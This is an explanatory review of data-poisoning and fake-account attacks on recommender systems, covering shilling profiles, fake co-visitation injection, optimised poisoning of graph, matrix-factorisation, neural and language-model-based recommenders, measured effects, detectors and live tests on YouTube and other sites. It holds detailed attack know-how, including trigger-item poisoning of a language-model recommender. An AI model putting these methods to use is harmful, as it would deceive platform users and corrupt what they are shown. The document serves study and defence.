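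Nobody appears to have shown that a constant number of poisons is enough for targeted misclassification as datasets grow. The nearest evidence is the image-text results, with three poisons in one dataset and 15 in another, but these are too few to settle the question. In image classification, Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the share at 1% while making the dataset a hundred times larger, and one attack became stronger while another became much weaker. A proper test would keep the target and the poisons fixed and add clean data in stages, some of it similar to the target and some not, because the answer may well depend on that similarity.

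## How does fake activity change what a recommender shows?

An attacker who wants a recommender to promote a torch can easily open an account and give the torch five stars, but making that rating affect what other people see is harder. Depending on the system, the fake account has to resemble those of real customers, or its activity has to link the torch to items those customers already look at.

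### Posing as a similar customer

Early attacks were mostly on user-based systems, which recommend what similar people liked. *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems* (Mobasher, Burke and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of Eve, an author who adds three fake readers to a book site and has them all give her book the top rating. Before the attack, the site would have predicted that a reader named Alice would give the book 2 out of 5. Afterwards, one of the fake readers is the closest match to Alice, and the prediction rises to 5.

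Real systems combine the opinions of several similar users, or neighbours. The system that Mobasher and colleagues attacked used the 20 most similar and this formula:

predicted rating = r̄ᵤ + Σ sim(u, v) × (rᵥ − r̄ᵥ) ÷ Σ |sim(u, v)|

Here r̄ᵤ is Alice's average rating over all the books she has rated, rᵥ is neighbour v's rating of Eve's book, and r̄ᵥ is that neighbour's own average. The similarity sim(u, v) is a correlation, which is high if the two people tend to rate the same books above their averages and the same books below. The formula starts from Alice's average and adds how far each neighbour rated Eve's book above or below their own average, with more weight for neighbours more similar to Alice.

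Suppose Alice's average rating is 3.5 and her 20 neighbours are all equally similar to her. If each of them rated Eve's book one point below their own average, the predicted rating for Alice is 2.5. Now suppose ten fake users replace ten of these neighbours. Each has an average of 3.5 and gives the book a 5, which is 1.5 points higher. The 20 neighbours' ratings of the book are now 0.25 points above their own averages, on average, instead of one point below, so the prediction rises to 3.75.

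To become neighbours, the fake users need ratings for other books too, which researchers call filler ratings. The main early attacks differ in how they choose them:

| Profile | Filler items | Filler ratings | What the attacker has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any | Random, centred on the average rating for the whole site | The site's average rating |
| Average | Any | Close to each item's own average | The average for every item rated |
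| Bandwagon | A few best-sellers and some random items | Maximum for the best-sellers, random for the rest | Which items are popular |
| Segment | Favourites of a chosen group and some other items | Maximum for the favourites, lowest for the rest | What the group likes |

A random profile is easy to make but resembles other people's tastes only by chance. In *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, Lam and Riedl (2004) drew the film ratings for theirs from a normal distribution with a mean of 3.6 and a standard deviation of 1.1. An average profile, which gives each film its average rating, works better. Most people rate a widely loved film above their own average and a bad one below it, so the profile's ratings will agree at least slightly with those of many users.

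A bandwagon profile exploits the fact that a few items get most of the attention. Eve can give top ratings to current best-sellers, which many readers have also rated and which she can identify without any data from the site. Copying real users' profiles and adding a high rating for the target would be the closest imitation, but outsiders rarely have access to complete profiles.

The number of filler ratings also matters. Lam and Riedl point out that practical systems reduce the similarity between two users who have few ratings in common. Fake users with few ratings had worked poorly against such systems, so Lam and Riedl made each fake user rate every film. Genuine users rarely rate that many, so these accounts stand out, and later researchers usually limited each fake user to 10 or 20 filler ratings.

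### When the system compares items

An item-based system predicts Alice's opinion of Eve's book from how Alice rated similar books. Eve can't change those ratings, and fake users supply only some of the ratings that determine which books are similar. Mobasher and colleagues report that average and bandwagon profiles work poorly against these systems, but segment profiles can be highly effective.

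If Eve has written a fantasy novel for children, she would like the system to treat it as similar to the Harry Potter books. The system measures the similarity of two books i and j by adding up

(rᵤᵢ − r̄ᵤ) × (rᵤⱼ − r̄ᵤ)

over all users u, then dividing by a measure of how widely the ratings vary. A user adds a large positive amount if they rated both books far above their own average.

Suppose a fake user rates 20 books, giving a 5 to Eve's book and four Harry Potter books and a 1 to the other 15. The user's average rating is 2, so the 5s are 3 points above it and the 1s are 1 point below. For Eve's book and any of the Harry Potter books, this user adds 3 × 3 = 9 to the sum. For Eve's book and a gardening book rated 1, the user adds 3 × (−1) = −3. The profile therefore makes Eve's book look more similar to the Harry Potter books and less similar to the other 15.

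This is also why the low ratings are useful. If the fake user gave all 20 books a 5, every rating would equal the user's average and the profile would add nothing. An average profile adds little for a similar reason. If its average rating is 3.5 and it gives Eve's book a 5 and a Harry Potter book a 4, it adds only 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 before the division.

Segment profiles also help the attacker avoid wasting effort on people who would never buy the product. Eve gains little if the recommender shows her novel to gardeners, and Lam and Riedl point out that an out-of-place recommendation may arouse suspicion.

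A higher predicted rating may not be enough to get an item recommended. If Alice's site shows only ten books and the tenth has a predicted rating of 4.5, raising Eve's book from 2.5 to 3.75 doesn't change what Alice sees. Lam and Riedl argued for judging attacks by their effect on the recommendation list, since shops mostly show lists, and later work generally used the hit ratio.

### Recommendations from shared visits

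Some recommenders use visits instead of ratings. A list headed "people who viewed this also viewed" typically shows items that people looked at in the same session. The system counts these shared views, called co-visitations, as signs that the items are related. In *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems* (2017), Yang and Gong showed how an attacker could exploit this by repeatedly viewing a target item together with another item, called the anchor, to get the target onto the anchor's list.

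Raw counts of shared visits would fill every list with the most popular items, so the system corrects for popularity. It scores two items i and j as

sᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ / f(wᵢ, wⱼ),

where wᵢⱼ is the number of shared visits, wᵢ and wⱼ are the total visits to each item, and f is a function that grows with both totals. The system then recommends the items with the highest scores next to the anchor.

Yang and Gong took two versions of f from published descriptions of commercial systems. A 2010 description of YouTube's system used the product wᵢ × wⱼ, and a 2003 description of Amazon's implied the square root of that product. The square root comes from representing each item as a list with a 1 for every user who viewed it and a 0 for every other user. The cosine of the angle between two such lists is the number of users who viewed both items divided by √(wᵢ × wⱼ).

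Neither description reliably shows how these sites work now. Google researchers had already described a neural recommender for YouTube when Yang and Gong wrote their paper, and Yang and Gong were unsure whether their attack would work on it.

### A worked example

Take an anchor with 1,000 visits. The weakest item on its list has 5,000 visits in total and shares 100 of them with the anchor. With the square-root form, that item's score is

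100 / √(1,000 × 5,000) ≈ 0.0447.

The attacker has a new item with no visits at all and views it m times, always together with the anchor. The new item then has m visits, all of them shared, while the anchor has 1,000 + m. The new item gets onto the list if

m / √((1,000 + m) × m) > 100 / √((1,000 + m) × 5,000).

The anchor's visits appear on both sides and cancel out, which leaves √m > 100 / √5,000, or m > 2. The new item ties with the weakest item at two shared visits and passes it at three:

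| Shared visits | Score of the new item | Score of the weakest listed item |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0316 | 0.0447 |
| 2 | 0.0447 | 0.0447 |
| 3 | 0.0547 | 0.0447 |
| 100 | 0.3015 | 0.0426 |

Three visits can produce a higher score than 100 because the score depends heavily on the fraction of an item's visits that it shares with the anchor. The weakest listed item shares only 2% of its visits, while the new item shares all of its own. With the product form, one visit would be enough.

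A site that used only this score would recommend almost anything that two or three people happened to view together. YouTube's 2010 system avoided this by leaving out items whose total visits fell below a threshold. If the site in the example requires 100 visits, the attacker has to make 100 instead of three. By then the new item's score is about seven times what it needs to be, so the threshold determines how many visits the attack needs, and the score hardly matters.

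The rule makes less difference for an item that already has an audience. Suppose the target has 1,000 genuine visits, none of them shared with the anchor. It passes the threshold, but those visits lower its score, so the attacker needs 46 shared visits to get it onto the list.

An attacker can also promote the new item next to several anchors. All the visits count towards the threshold, so dividing the same 100 visits among six anchors like this one gets the item onto all six lists. But visits shared with one anchor count as unrelated visits for the others and lower the item's score with them. With n such anchors, each needs more than 2n shared visits, for a total of more than 2n². From seven anchors on, the score rather than the threshold again determines how many visits the attacker needs, and 20 anchors would take 820.

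### Which anchors are worth attacking?

An anchor is useful only if people look at it. Yang and Gong assume that popular items stay popular, so they use an anchor's share of all past visits to estimate the probability that the next visitor will view it. The attacker wants to maximise the sum of these probabilities over the chosen anchors without exceeding a fixed number of fake visits.

An attacker who can make only a limited number of fake visits may do better with several moderately popular anchors than with one very popular one. The items on a popular anchor's list tend to share many visits with it, so the attacker needs more fake visits to displace one of them. Suppose one anchor has 5,000 visits and would take 400 fake visits to attack, while another has 1,000 and would take 50. The smaller anchor has 20 past visits for each fake visit needed, compared with 12.5 for the larger.

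An attacker would need the site's own records of shared visits to calculate exactly how many fake visits each anchor requires. An outsider has to estimate this number from what the site displays, such as recommendation lists and, on some sites, view counts. Yang and Gong also calculate the number for each anchor separately, ignoring that visits shared with one anchor lower the target's score with the others. Their method therefore underestimates how many fake visits are needed to attack many anchors with a new item.

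Removing an item from a list usually takes more fake visits than adding one, because the attacker can't delete genuine shared visits. If a competitor's product is third on a list of five, the attacker has to raise the fourth, fifth and sixth items above it.

The effects can spread beyond the list next to the anchor. The 2010 YouTube system created personal recommendations by combining the lists for all the videos a person had watched, so a target that got onto one of those lists became a candidate for that person's recommendations.

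### Choosing ratings for a system that learns

In neighbour-based and co-visitation systems, the attacker can calculate the effect of fake activity directly from a formula. Many other recommenders train a model on the table of users and items, so the attacker faces the same nested problem as someone poisoning a classifier.

*Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* states this problem in a form that fits any recommender based on ratings. The attacker controls m fake users and chooses their ratings to

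maximise h(t), the hit ratio of the target item t after the attack,

on the conditions that each fake user rates at most n items besides the target and that every rating is a whole number from 0 to the site's maximum, with 0 meaning no rating.

An attacker can change a photograph's pixels in small, continuous steps, but a fake user either rates a film or doesn't. On a site with 1,682 films, there are about 5 × 10²⁵ ways to choose ten filler films for one fake user to rate alongside the target, even before deciding what ratings to give them. The hit ratio is also hard to optimise because it changes only when the target enters or leaves somebody's list. Moving the target from 30th place to 15th doesn't change a top-ten hit ratio, so the attacker can't use the gradient to tell which changes help.

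The usual solution is to simplify the problem in three ways. The attacker adds the fake users one at a time, treats the ratings as continuous numbers and replaces the hit ratio with a smooth loss. For each genuine user, the loss compares the target's score with the score of every item on that user's list, using the function

g(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x/b)),

where x is the listed item's score minus the target's and b sets how gradual the change is. If b is 0.01, the loss is 0.88 when the target is 0.02 behind, 0.5 when they are level and 0.12 when the target is 0.02 ahead. Gradient descent can then reduce the loss even before the target reaches the list.

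### Paths through a network of ratings

A graph-based recommender links each user to the items they have rated. To recommend items to a user named Ben, it simulates a random walk that starts with Ben, moves to an item he rated, then to another person who rated that item, and so on. The walk is more likely to follow links with higher ratings. At each step, it returns to Ben with a fixed probability, which the experiments set at 0.3. The system recommends the items that the walk visits most often, leaving out those Ben has already rated.

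A fake user gives the walk a new path to the target. Suppose Ben has rated a tent, and the tent has ten five-star ratings, one from a fake user. That fake user has also given five stars to the target and nine other items. Leaving aside returns to Ben, the walk goes from the tent to the fake user one time in ten, and from the fake user to the target one time in eleven. From the tent, the walk therefore takes this path to the target one time in 110.

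The example shows two trade-offs for the attacker. Adding fillers connects the fake user to more people but makes each path to the target less likely. A filler with few ratings is easier to dominate but leads to fewer people. To balance these effects, the optimisation computes how each of the fake user's ratings would change the probabilities of the walk. Those probabilities are the solution to a set of linear equations, so the attacker can get their gradient by solving a second set, with no need to trace back through a long training run.

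### Matrix factorisation and influence functions

Matrix factorisation represents each user and each item by a short list of numbers, known as latent factors. The predicted rating is

r̂ᵤᵢ = xᵤ · yᵢ,

the sum of the products of the corresponding entries in the user's list xᵤ and the item's list yᵢ. One entry might roughly correspond to a taste for guitar music, though nobody assigns it that meaning. Training adjusts all the lists to minimise the squared errors on the known ratings, plus a penalty λ for large values.

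Fang, Gong and Liu (2020), in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, avoid retraining the model for each change to a fake rating. When training is complete, the pulls of all the ratings on an item's factors balance. If one fake rating changes slightly, the factors have to shift by a certain amount to restore the balance, and the attacker can calculate that amount. With only one factor per item, the shift for each unit of change in the rating is

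z / (λ + Σxᵤ² + z²),

where z is the fake user's factor and the sum covers the genuine users who rated the item. The calculation assumes that the genuine users' factors don't change.

Suppose every factor and λ equal 1. The shift is 1/5, or 0.2, if three genuine users have rated the item, and 1/100, or 0.01, if 98 have. Each additional genuine rating reduces the shift, which helps explain why attackers can promote obscure items more easily than the items' low popularity would suggest.

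The influence function in the paper's title has a different job. It estimates how much the predictions for the target would change if a particular genuine rating were missing. Finding out directly would mean removing the rating and training again, once for every rating in the data. The influence function instead uses the gradients at the end of training and the curvature of the loss, which determines how far the factors would move after a small push:

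change in prediction ≈ (1/|E|) ∇r̂ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ

Here |E| is the number of ratings, ∇ℓ is the gradient of the missing rating's loss, H⁻¹ is the inverse of the curvature matrix, and ∇r̂ measures how the prediction changes with the model's parameters. Fang and colleagues add up the sizes of these changes across each person's ratings and keep the 400 people with the largest totals. They choose the fake ratings to get the target onto those people's lists.

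In most of the tests, concentrating on the 400 influential users gave a slightly higher hit ratio across all genuine users than optimising for everybody, even though the attacker wants as many people as possible to see the item. The measure of influence adds up the influence of individuals, so it doesn't account for overlap between people with similar tastes.

### Neural recommenders and a substitute model

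Among recommenders, neural ones pose the poisoning problem most like the nested one for classifiers. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* studies NeuMF, which combines matrix factorisation with a multilayer neural network. Methods that adjust pixels don't carry over easily, because NeuMF receives only the identities of a user and an item, and an identity can't be changed slightly. Optimising the ratings would also mean retraining the model thousands of times, and the data are so sparse that random variation between training runs could hide the effect of a small change.

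The researchers approach the problem from the other end. They train a substitute, which they call a poison model, to behave as the recommender would after a successful attack. Its loss is

l = L + λG,

where L is the recommender's ordinary training loss, G is small when the target ranks highly for many users, and λ sets the balance. The ordinary loss is there because the real recommender will still be trying to predict people's tastes accurately. A substitute that promoted the target but got everything else wrong would be a poor guide to it.

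The attacker first trains the substitute model normally on the genuine data plus a fake user who has rated only the target item. A second stage of training adds the attacker's goal. The substitute then predicts which other items the fake user would like, and the attacker uses the highest-scoring ones as fillers. The reasoning is that a model tends to give high scores to items a user has rated, so these predictions suggest what kind of user would lead the real recommender to the same state as the substitute.

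This is a heuristic, so a recommender trained on the resulting fake users may not resemble the substitute. The predictions are also unstable, and fake users with nearly identical fillers would connect the target to only a few items. To vary the fillers, the attacker multiplies an item's selection weight by a constant such as 0.9 each time a fake user rates it. After three uses, the weight is 0.9³, or about 0.73, so another item with a slightly lower score can take its place.

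The graph-based, matrix-factorisation and neural attacks use optimisation mainly to choose the filler items. They draw the filler ratings from a normal distribution fitted to each item's genuine ratings, much as in the old average profile. The fake ratings have to look like an ordinary customer's, just as a photograph used to poison a classifier has to stay consistent with its label. In the neural experiments, the recommender recorded only whether a user had rated an item, so the star values served only to disguise the fake accounts.

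## How many fake users did experiments need?

Researchers usually test these attacks offline. They add fake users to a copy of a public dataset, train a recommender on it, and measure the target item's hit ratio. They don't have to open accounts on a real website, so they can repeat the test with different targets, recommenders and numbers of fake users.

The results varied far more than the share of poisoned data. In one experiment, 58 fake users got the target onto about 2,600 more people's recommendation lists, while in another, 526 fake users got it onto about 17 more.

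### Two early results

Fang and colleagues attacked a matrix-factorisation recommender trained on 504,713 ratings by 11,534 users of the review site Yelp. The attacker knew all the ratings and the recommender's settings. Each fake user rated the target item and 20 filler items. Before the attack, a target appeared in the top-ten recommendations of 0.15% of users, averaged over ten randomly chosen targets. With 0.5% fake users, or 58 accounts, that average rose to 22.6%, and with 1% it rose to 44%.

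Many of these fake users were easy to spot. Fang and colleagues trained a classifier on six statistics of each user's ratings and removed the accounts it flagged, which cut the hit ratio from 22.6% to 4.7%. But the classifier was trained on 800 fake users made by the same attack, and a real platform would rarely have such examples.

A year later, *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* reported much smaller effects on the neural recommender NeuMF. The dataset was MovieLens 100K, with 943 users and 1,682 films, and the attacker again knew everything. With 1% fake users, or nine accounts, the average hit ratio of random targets rose from 0.25% to 0.46%. With 5%, it reached 1.51%.

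Most of the difference must come from the datasets and recommenders rather than the quality of the attacks. Both papers also tested an older method, projected gradient ascent, with 1% fake users, and it reached a hit ratio of 41.6% on the Yelp data and 0.35% on MovieLens 100K.

### Using a second item to carry the target

In IndirectAD, published in November 2025, Mao and colleagues lowered the share of fake users to 0.1% and 0.05%. They argue that promoting an item directly, such as a political hat, is inefficient when the target users have no interest in it. The attacker instead promotes something those users would readily buy, such as a headband, and has every fake user interact with both items. The recommender learns that the two go together, so promoting the headband also helps promote the hat.

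They call the headband the trigger item, although nobody has to click on it for the attack to work. To choose it, the attacker trains a substitute recommender on half the data and tries one step of an ordinary promotion attack on each candidate. The item whose attack loss falls most becomes the trigger. The attacker then creates fake users with random histories that include both items, and adjusts the rest of each history to reduce

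α × (loss for the target) + (1 − α) × (loss for the trigger).

The experiments used an α of 0.5, so both items count equally. After every adjustment, the software makes sure that both are still in each history.

On Amazon book data, the attacker targeted one of ten groups of users with similar histories. With 0.1% fake users, IndirectAD raised the target's hit ratio in that group from zero to 1.14% on WRMF, a matrix-factorisation recommender of the same type as the substitute, and to 0.76% on each of two neural recommenders. A strong earlier attack reached at most 0.10%. With 0.05% fake users, IndirectAD reached between 0.10% and 0.48%. All hit ratios are for lists of 20.

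Results on the other three datasets were similar or weaker. With 0.1% fake users, the hit ratio on the games platform Steam rose from zero to 0.8–0.9%, depending on the recommender. For Amazon's arts and crafts products, it reached 0.1–0.8%. In MovieLens 1M, where 0.1% is six accounts, the attack raised the share of lists containing the target film from 5.4–6.4% to 6.2–6.7%.

These effects are small, and some may amount to only a few people. The book percentages exactly match 12, 8 and 8 people in a group of 1,050. If the group was that size, the eightfold advantage over the earlier attack on one of the neural recommenders was the difference between eight people and one. The method also depends on finding a trigger that suits everybody in the group. When the attacker targeted a random third of all users, the hit ratio on WRMF was 0.40% instead of 1.14%.

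Mao and colleagues say that earlier attacks typically needed more than 1% of users to have a noticeable effect. The Yelp result contradicts this, at least for an attacker who knows everything about the recommender. IndirectAD's advantage is that it needs only half the data and works on recommenders the attacker hasn't seen.

Mao and colleagues also suggest that the target would appear more often to people who had just bought the trigger. They didn't test this, but a later attack relies on it.

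### Recommenders that write item codes

Some newer recommenders work more like language models. Each item has a short code made of tokens, and items with similar descriptions tend to have similar codes. In one such system, the codes for a digital caliper and a digital angle gauge both start with 104. The recommender reads the codes of the items in a person's history and generates the next item's code one token at a time. It keeps several likely codes as it goes, and the items with those codes become the recommendation list. Large short-video platforms have started to use these recommenders.

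*AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) attacked a recommender built on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The targets were unpopular items, each paired with a trigger from the 20 most popular items. Some of the injected histories consisted of random items followed by the target, while others had the trigger just before the target. Both types contained the target equally often.

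Zhang and colleagues then gave the clean and poisoned recommenders the same genuine histories, all ending with the trigger, and measured how much more often the poisoned one put the target in its top ten. With 1% of histories injected, the increase on Amazon's industrial products was 43.3 percentage points when the injected histories contained the trigger and 0.1 when they didn't. The trigger gives the recommender the same cue for the target in every injected history, whereas random histories put the target after a different item each time, so the recommender learns no reliable cue. The attack resembles Yang and Gong's fake co-visitations, except that the order of the items matters.

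The full AlignPoison method also chooses the one or two items that come before the trigger. The attacker sends short histories to the recommender and looks for those after which it already ranks the trigger highly. Of these, the attacker prefers histories made of items that the recommender suggests often, because genuine users are more likely to have them. This table gives the increase in top-ten appearances, in percentage points:

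| Dataset | Injected histories | Random items, then target | Random items, trigger, target | AlignPoison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon industrial products | 0.5% | 0.3 | 19.9 | 36.7 |
| Amazon industrial products | 1% | 0.1 | 43.3 | 52.4 |
| Amazon office products | 0.5% | 0.0 | 15.0 | 21.5 |
| Amazon office products | 1% | 0.0 | 33.5 | 33.9 |
| MicroLens short videos | 0.5% | 0.0 | 11.3 | 23.2 |
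| MicroLens short videos | 1% | 1.3 | 9.8 | 23.0 |

On the Amazon data, the trigger accounts for most of the effect at 1%. Choosing the earlier items carefully added only 0.4 points for office products, though it mattered more for videos and at the lower share. Doubling the number of poisons made no difference to AlignPoison on the videos. Zhang and colleagues list a single random seed for training, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

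The injected histories are divided among all the targets, so each target's share of the data is even lower than the table suggests. If there were 20 targets, each had about 0.05% of the data.

But these increases apply only to people whose latest item is the trigger, so they aren't comparable with ordinary hit ratios. If 2% of shoppers have just bought the trigger, an increase of 52.4 points among them adds about one point across all shoppers, roughly the size of IndirectAD's best results. A seller might still prefer the smaller audience, since people who have just bought a caliper are more likely to buy a related tool than other shoppers are.

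The attacker needs the full catalogue and a way to submit made-up histories and see the recommendations, requirements that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The attacker doesn't need the model, the item codes or anybody's real history. About 100 queries were enough to get nearly the full effect on MicroLens.

Poisoning had little effect on accuracy on the Amazon data. On MicroLens, the fraction of people whose actual next video was in the top ten fell from 0.06 to 0.04 with 0.5% injected histories and to 0.05 with 1%. The fall to 0.04 is a drop of a third, though Zhang and colleagues call the effect minor.

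The experiments also tested two ways of detecting the fake users. One starts with a few suspicious accounts and spreads suspicion to others through shared items. When set to wrongly flag 1% of genuine users, it caught 0% to 1.2% of the fake ones, no better than guessing. The other looks for histories that the recommender represents unusually. It rated a fake history as more suspicious than a genuine one 64% to 71% of the time, compared with 88% to 94% for an attack that put popular items before the trigger. Neither method checked for repeated pairs of items, although all the fake histories for a given target end with the same pair.

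Mao and colleagues had tried the first detector on IndirectAD and concluded that the attack is hard to detect, because the detector's score (AUC) never exceeded 0.22. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. At 0.22, the detector usually rated fake users as less suspicious than genuine ones, so a platform that reversed the ranking would get 0.78. The result is therefore poor evidence that the fake users are hard to tell from genuine ones.

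### Fans instead of fake users

Genuine users can also coordinate to change recommendations. Joachim Baumann and Celestine Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, studied how fans could get a streaming service to recommend a little-known artist. The fans add one of the artist's songs to their existing playlists, using a shared rule to decide where it goes. The experiment used a recommender that a major streaming company had made public.

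Fans who controlled less than 0.01% of the training data got the song, in the best case, 40 times as many recommendations as an average song that appeared equally often in the data. The gain therefore comes from the song's position in the playlists, not just from adding it to them.

The participants are real people with real playlists, so a platform looking for bots would find none. People could disagree about whether this is an attack, since the fans do want others to hear the song. But the technical effect is much like a poisoning attack's, because a small group changes what other listeners hear.

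### Do the attacks work on other recommenders?

Many of the attacks assume knowledge of the data or the recommender that outsiders don't have. The experiments suggest that having only part of the data does not weaken an attack much. On MovieLens 1M, the 2021 attack on NeuMF with 5% fake users reached a hit ratio of 0.99% when the attacker knew all the ratings and 0.92% when the attacker knew only 30% of them.

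Not knowing the recommender can be a bigger problem. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used WRMF as the substitute to develop an attack on MovieLens 1M with 1% fake users and access to all the genuine data. The attack raised the target's hit ratio in lists of ten by 32% when the victim was also WRMF, but by only 16% to 22% on three other recommenders.

They attribute this to overfitting, the same problem that Huang and colleagues met when they made image poisons against a single network. Xie and colleagues therefore look for slightly different weights at which the attack works badly, and improve the fake users against those:

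minimise, over the fake users, the maximum of L(w* + δ) over all changes δ no longer than ε.

Here w* is the substitute's weights after training on the poisoned data, L is the attacker's loss, and ε is a small distance. To estimate the worst δ, the software takes one step of length ε in the direction that increases L fastest. This adds little computation because it requires only one extra gradient per round.

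The next table gives hit ratios for lists of 20, where a hit means that at least one of five target films is on the list.

| Victim | No attack | Original attack | Improved attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF (same type as the substitute) | 6.14% | 7.43% | 7.83% |
| BPR | 2.94% | 3.33% | 4.34% |
| LightGCN | 4.17% | 4.91% | 6.42% |
| SGL | 1.71% | 1.96% | 2.29% |
| SimGCL | 1.52% | 2.03% | 2.34% |

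The improved attack's hit ratio was about 30% higher than the original attack's on BPR and LightGCN but only 5% higher on WRMF, as one would expect if overfitting had been the problem. (The paper's figure of 48% for BPR compares the improved attack with no attack.) Xie and colleagues also tried three defences in a test with lists of ten. All three weakened the improved attack, but on BPR and LightGCN it still did better against every defence than the original attack did with no defence.

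Their theoretical explanation is less convincing. They prove that if the victim's weights are within ε of the substitute's, the attacker's loss on the victim is at most

L(w*) + ε‖∇L(w*)‖ + ½Cε²,

where C limits how fast the gradient can change. The method lowers the first two terms. But there is little reason to expect a different recommender's weights to be that close. Even two matrix-factorisation models can make identical predictions with very different weights, because rotating all the user and item lists together leaves every predicted rating the same. The case for the method rests on the experiments.

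Some attacks lose little effectiveness when the recommender changes. The original attack, developed on WRMF, raised the hit ratio by 21% on WRMF and by 34% on SimGCL for lists of the same length. IndirectAD, also developed on WRMF, often worked as well on neural recommenders. It's true that success on one recommender doesn't guarantee success on another, but hiding which recommender is used isn't much protection by itself.

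### How many people does a fake user reach?

The last column below converts the change in hit ratio into a number of people, because an attack can produce a large percentage increase while reaching few people. The table omits IndirectAD and AlignPoison because their main results cover only selected users.

| Experiment | Data and recommender | Fake users | What the attacker knew | Hit ratio | Extra people reached |
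|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Yelp, matrix factorisation | 58 (0.5%) | Data and recommender | 0.15% → 22.6% | About 2,600 |
| *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* | MovieLens 100K, NeuMF | 9 (1%) | Data and recommender | 0.25% → 0.46% | 2 |
| *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* | MovieLens 1M, NeuMF | 302 (5%) | Data and recommender | 0.17% → 0.99% | 50 |
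| Xie and colleagues, improved attack | MovieLens 1M, BPR | 60 (1%) | Data only | 2.94% → 4.34% | 84 |
| Xie and colleagues, improved attack | Amazon books, WRMF | 526 (1%) | Data; substitute of the same type | 0.16% → 0.19% | 17 |

In three of the five experiments, the attacker needed more than one fake user for each extra person who saw the target. On the Yelp data, each fake user got the target shown to about 45 more people.

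*Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* suggests that recommenders are easier to poison when their data are sparse. Consistent with this, Yelp, where about 0.2% of user-item pairs have a rating, was easier to poison than MovieLens 100K, where about 6% do. But the attack barely worked on the Amazon books data, which are even sparser, with ratings for only 0.06% of pairs. The size of the catalogue may also matter, because a target book has to outrank more than 90,000 others to get onto a list.

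None of these experiments kept the number of fake users fixed while adding genuine ones, so they can't show whether manipulating a platform with 100 million users would take a hundred times as many fake accounts as manipulating one with a million.

### What offline tests leave out

In an offline test, every fake user gets into the training data unless the researchers add a detector, so the results don't reflect a platform's account controls. The recommender is also simpler than most commercial ones, which may use prices, stock levels, advertising and editorial rules as well as users' past behaviour.

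Researchers often remove items with few interactions from their datasets, but these are the items attackers would most like to promote, such as a seller's new product that has no interactions yet. Mao and colleagues left out items with fewer than five interactions, and Xie and colleagues set the minimum at 10 or 15 for two of their datasets. Even among the films that remained in MovieLens 1M, Xie and colleagues found that less popular ones were harder to promote. The improved attack raised their hit ratio on LightGCN from 0.46% to 0.88%, compared with 8.1% to 13.3% for popular films.

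The tests also stop after one retraining, before anyone reacts to the new lists. Genuine clicks on the target will strengthen the attack at the next retraining, but if people ignore the target, a recommender that learns from clicks may drop it. The hit ratio is the same in both cases because it measures only whether the target appears in the lists.

Most of these attackers also choose all their fake activity in advance, without adjusting it to what the recommender shows, so offline results may underestimate as well as overestimate what attackers can do.

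## What happened when researchers tested live commercial platforms?

Three groups tried to change what real sites recommended. Yang and Gong altered data that a site uses for all its visitors, which is data poisoning in the ordinary sense. Xing, Meng and colleagues (2013), in *Take This Personally*, mostly altered one person's history, so only that person saw different recommendations. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Manipulation on Recommender Systems through Web Injection*, tried both methods.

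### Three weeks on YouTube

Yang and Gong wrote a program that injected fake co-visitations between each target item and its anchors. They ran it from a single server against YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn, trying to promote 20 randomly chosen items and demote 20 on each site. They spent about a week estimating what the sites didn't disclose, then attacked for three weeks. Every 12 hours the program checked the recommendation lists and replaced any anchors on which it kept failing. They tested only lists based on views, because faking purchases would have meant buying the goods.

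On YouTube, the researchers first collected the titles, view counts and recommendation lists of about 100,000 videos. An anchor video had to share keywords or a category with the target video and have between 500 and 10,000 views. The program injected about 2,400 fake co-visitations every 12 hours and played the videos for about three minutes. The recommendation lists changed after a day or two.

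The attack worked on more than half of the chosen anchors, and on average each promoted video appeared in the recommendation lists of more than 200 other videos. For each promoted video, those anchors had more than 600,000 views in total, or roughly 3,000 apiece. These views came before the attack, and only people who watched an anchor afterward could have seen the promoted video next to it. Yang and Gong didn't measure how many did.

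Demotion also worked on more than half of the anchors, though it took more fake visits. This result is less certain because recommendation lists change on their own, so some of the demoted videos might have dropped off anyway, and Yang and Gong report no set of untouched videos for comparison. This is less of a concern for promotion, since a randomly chosen video is unlikely to appear beside 200 little-watched ones by chance.

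In a separate test, Yang and Gong tried to get a video into users' personal recommendations. To avoid involving real users, they created 25 YouTube accounts and had each watch up to 100 random videos and like or subscribe to some of them. They then injected fake co-visitations between a target video and the videos each account had publicly liked or subscribed to. They counted an attack on an account as successful if the target appeared among its first ten recommendations.

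They repeated the test with ten targets, and the target reached more of the accounts as they injected more co-visitations. With 5,000 injected co-visitations, fewer accounts had the target in the top five than in the top 20. The attack didn't touch the accounts' own histories, so it must have worked through the data that YouTube shared among all users. For the same reason, the test wasn't fully isolated from real viewers.

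### Why the other four sites were harder

| Site | Items collected | List places that counted | Fake co-visitations per 12 hours | Lists each promoted item joined, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | About 100,000 videos | 9 | About 2,400 | More than 200 |
| eBay | Over 7,000 products | 5 | 2,400 | Fewer than on YouTube |
| Amazon | Not stated | 4 | 3,000 | Shown only in a graph |
| Yelp | Over 4,000 restaurants | 3 | 3,000 | More than 20 |
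| LinkedIn | About 1,200 people | Not stated | Not stated | About 15 |

Yang and Gong blame the weaker eBay results mainly on not being able to see how popular items were. YouTube displays view counts, but on eBay they had to guess an item's popularity from purchases and reviews, and they wasted some visits on failed attempts. eBay also gave far more weight to registered users than to anonymous visitors, so they registered ten accounts by hand. The site removed sold-out products from its lists and didn't always show the lists, which further limited the choice of anchors.

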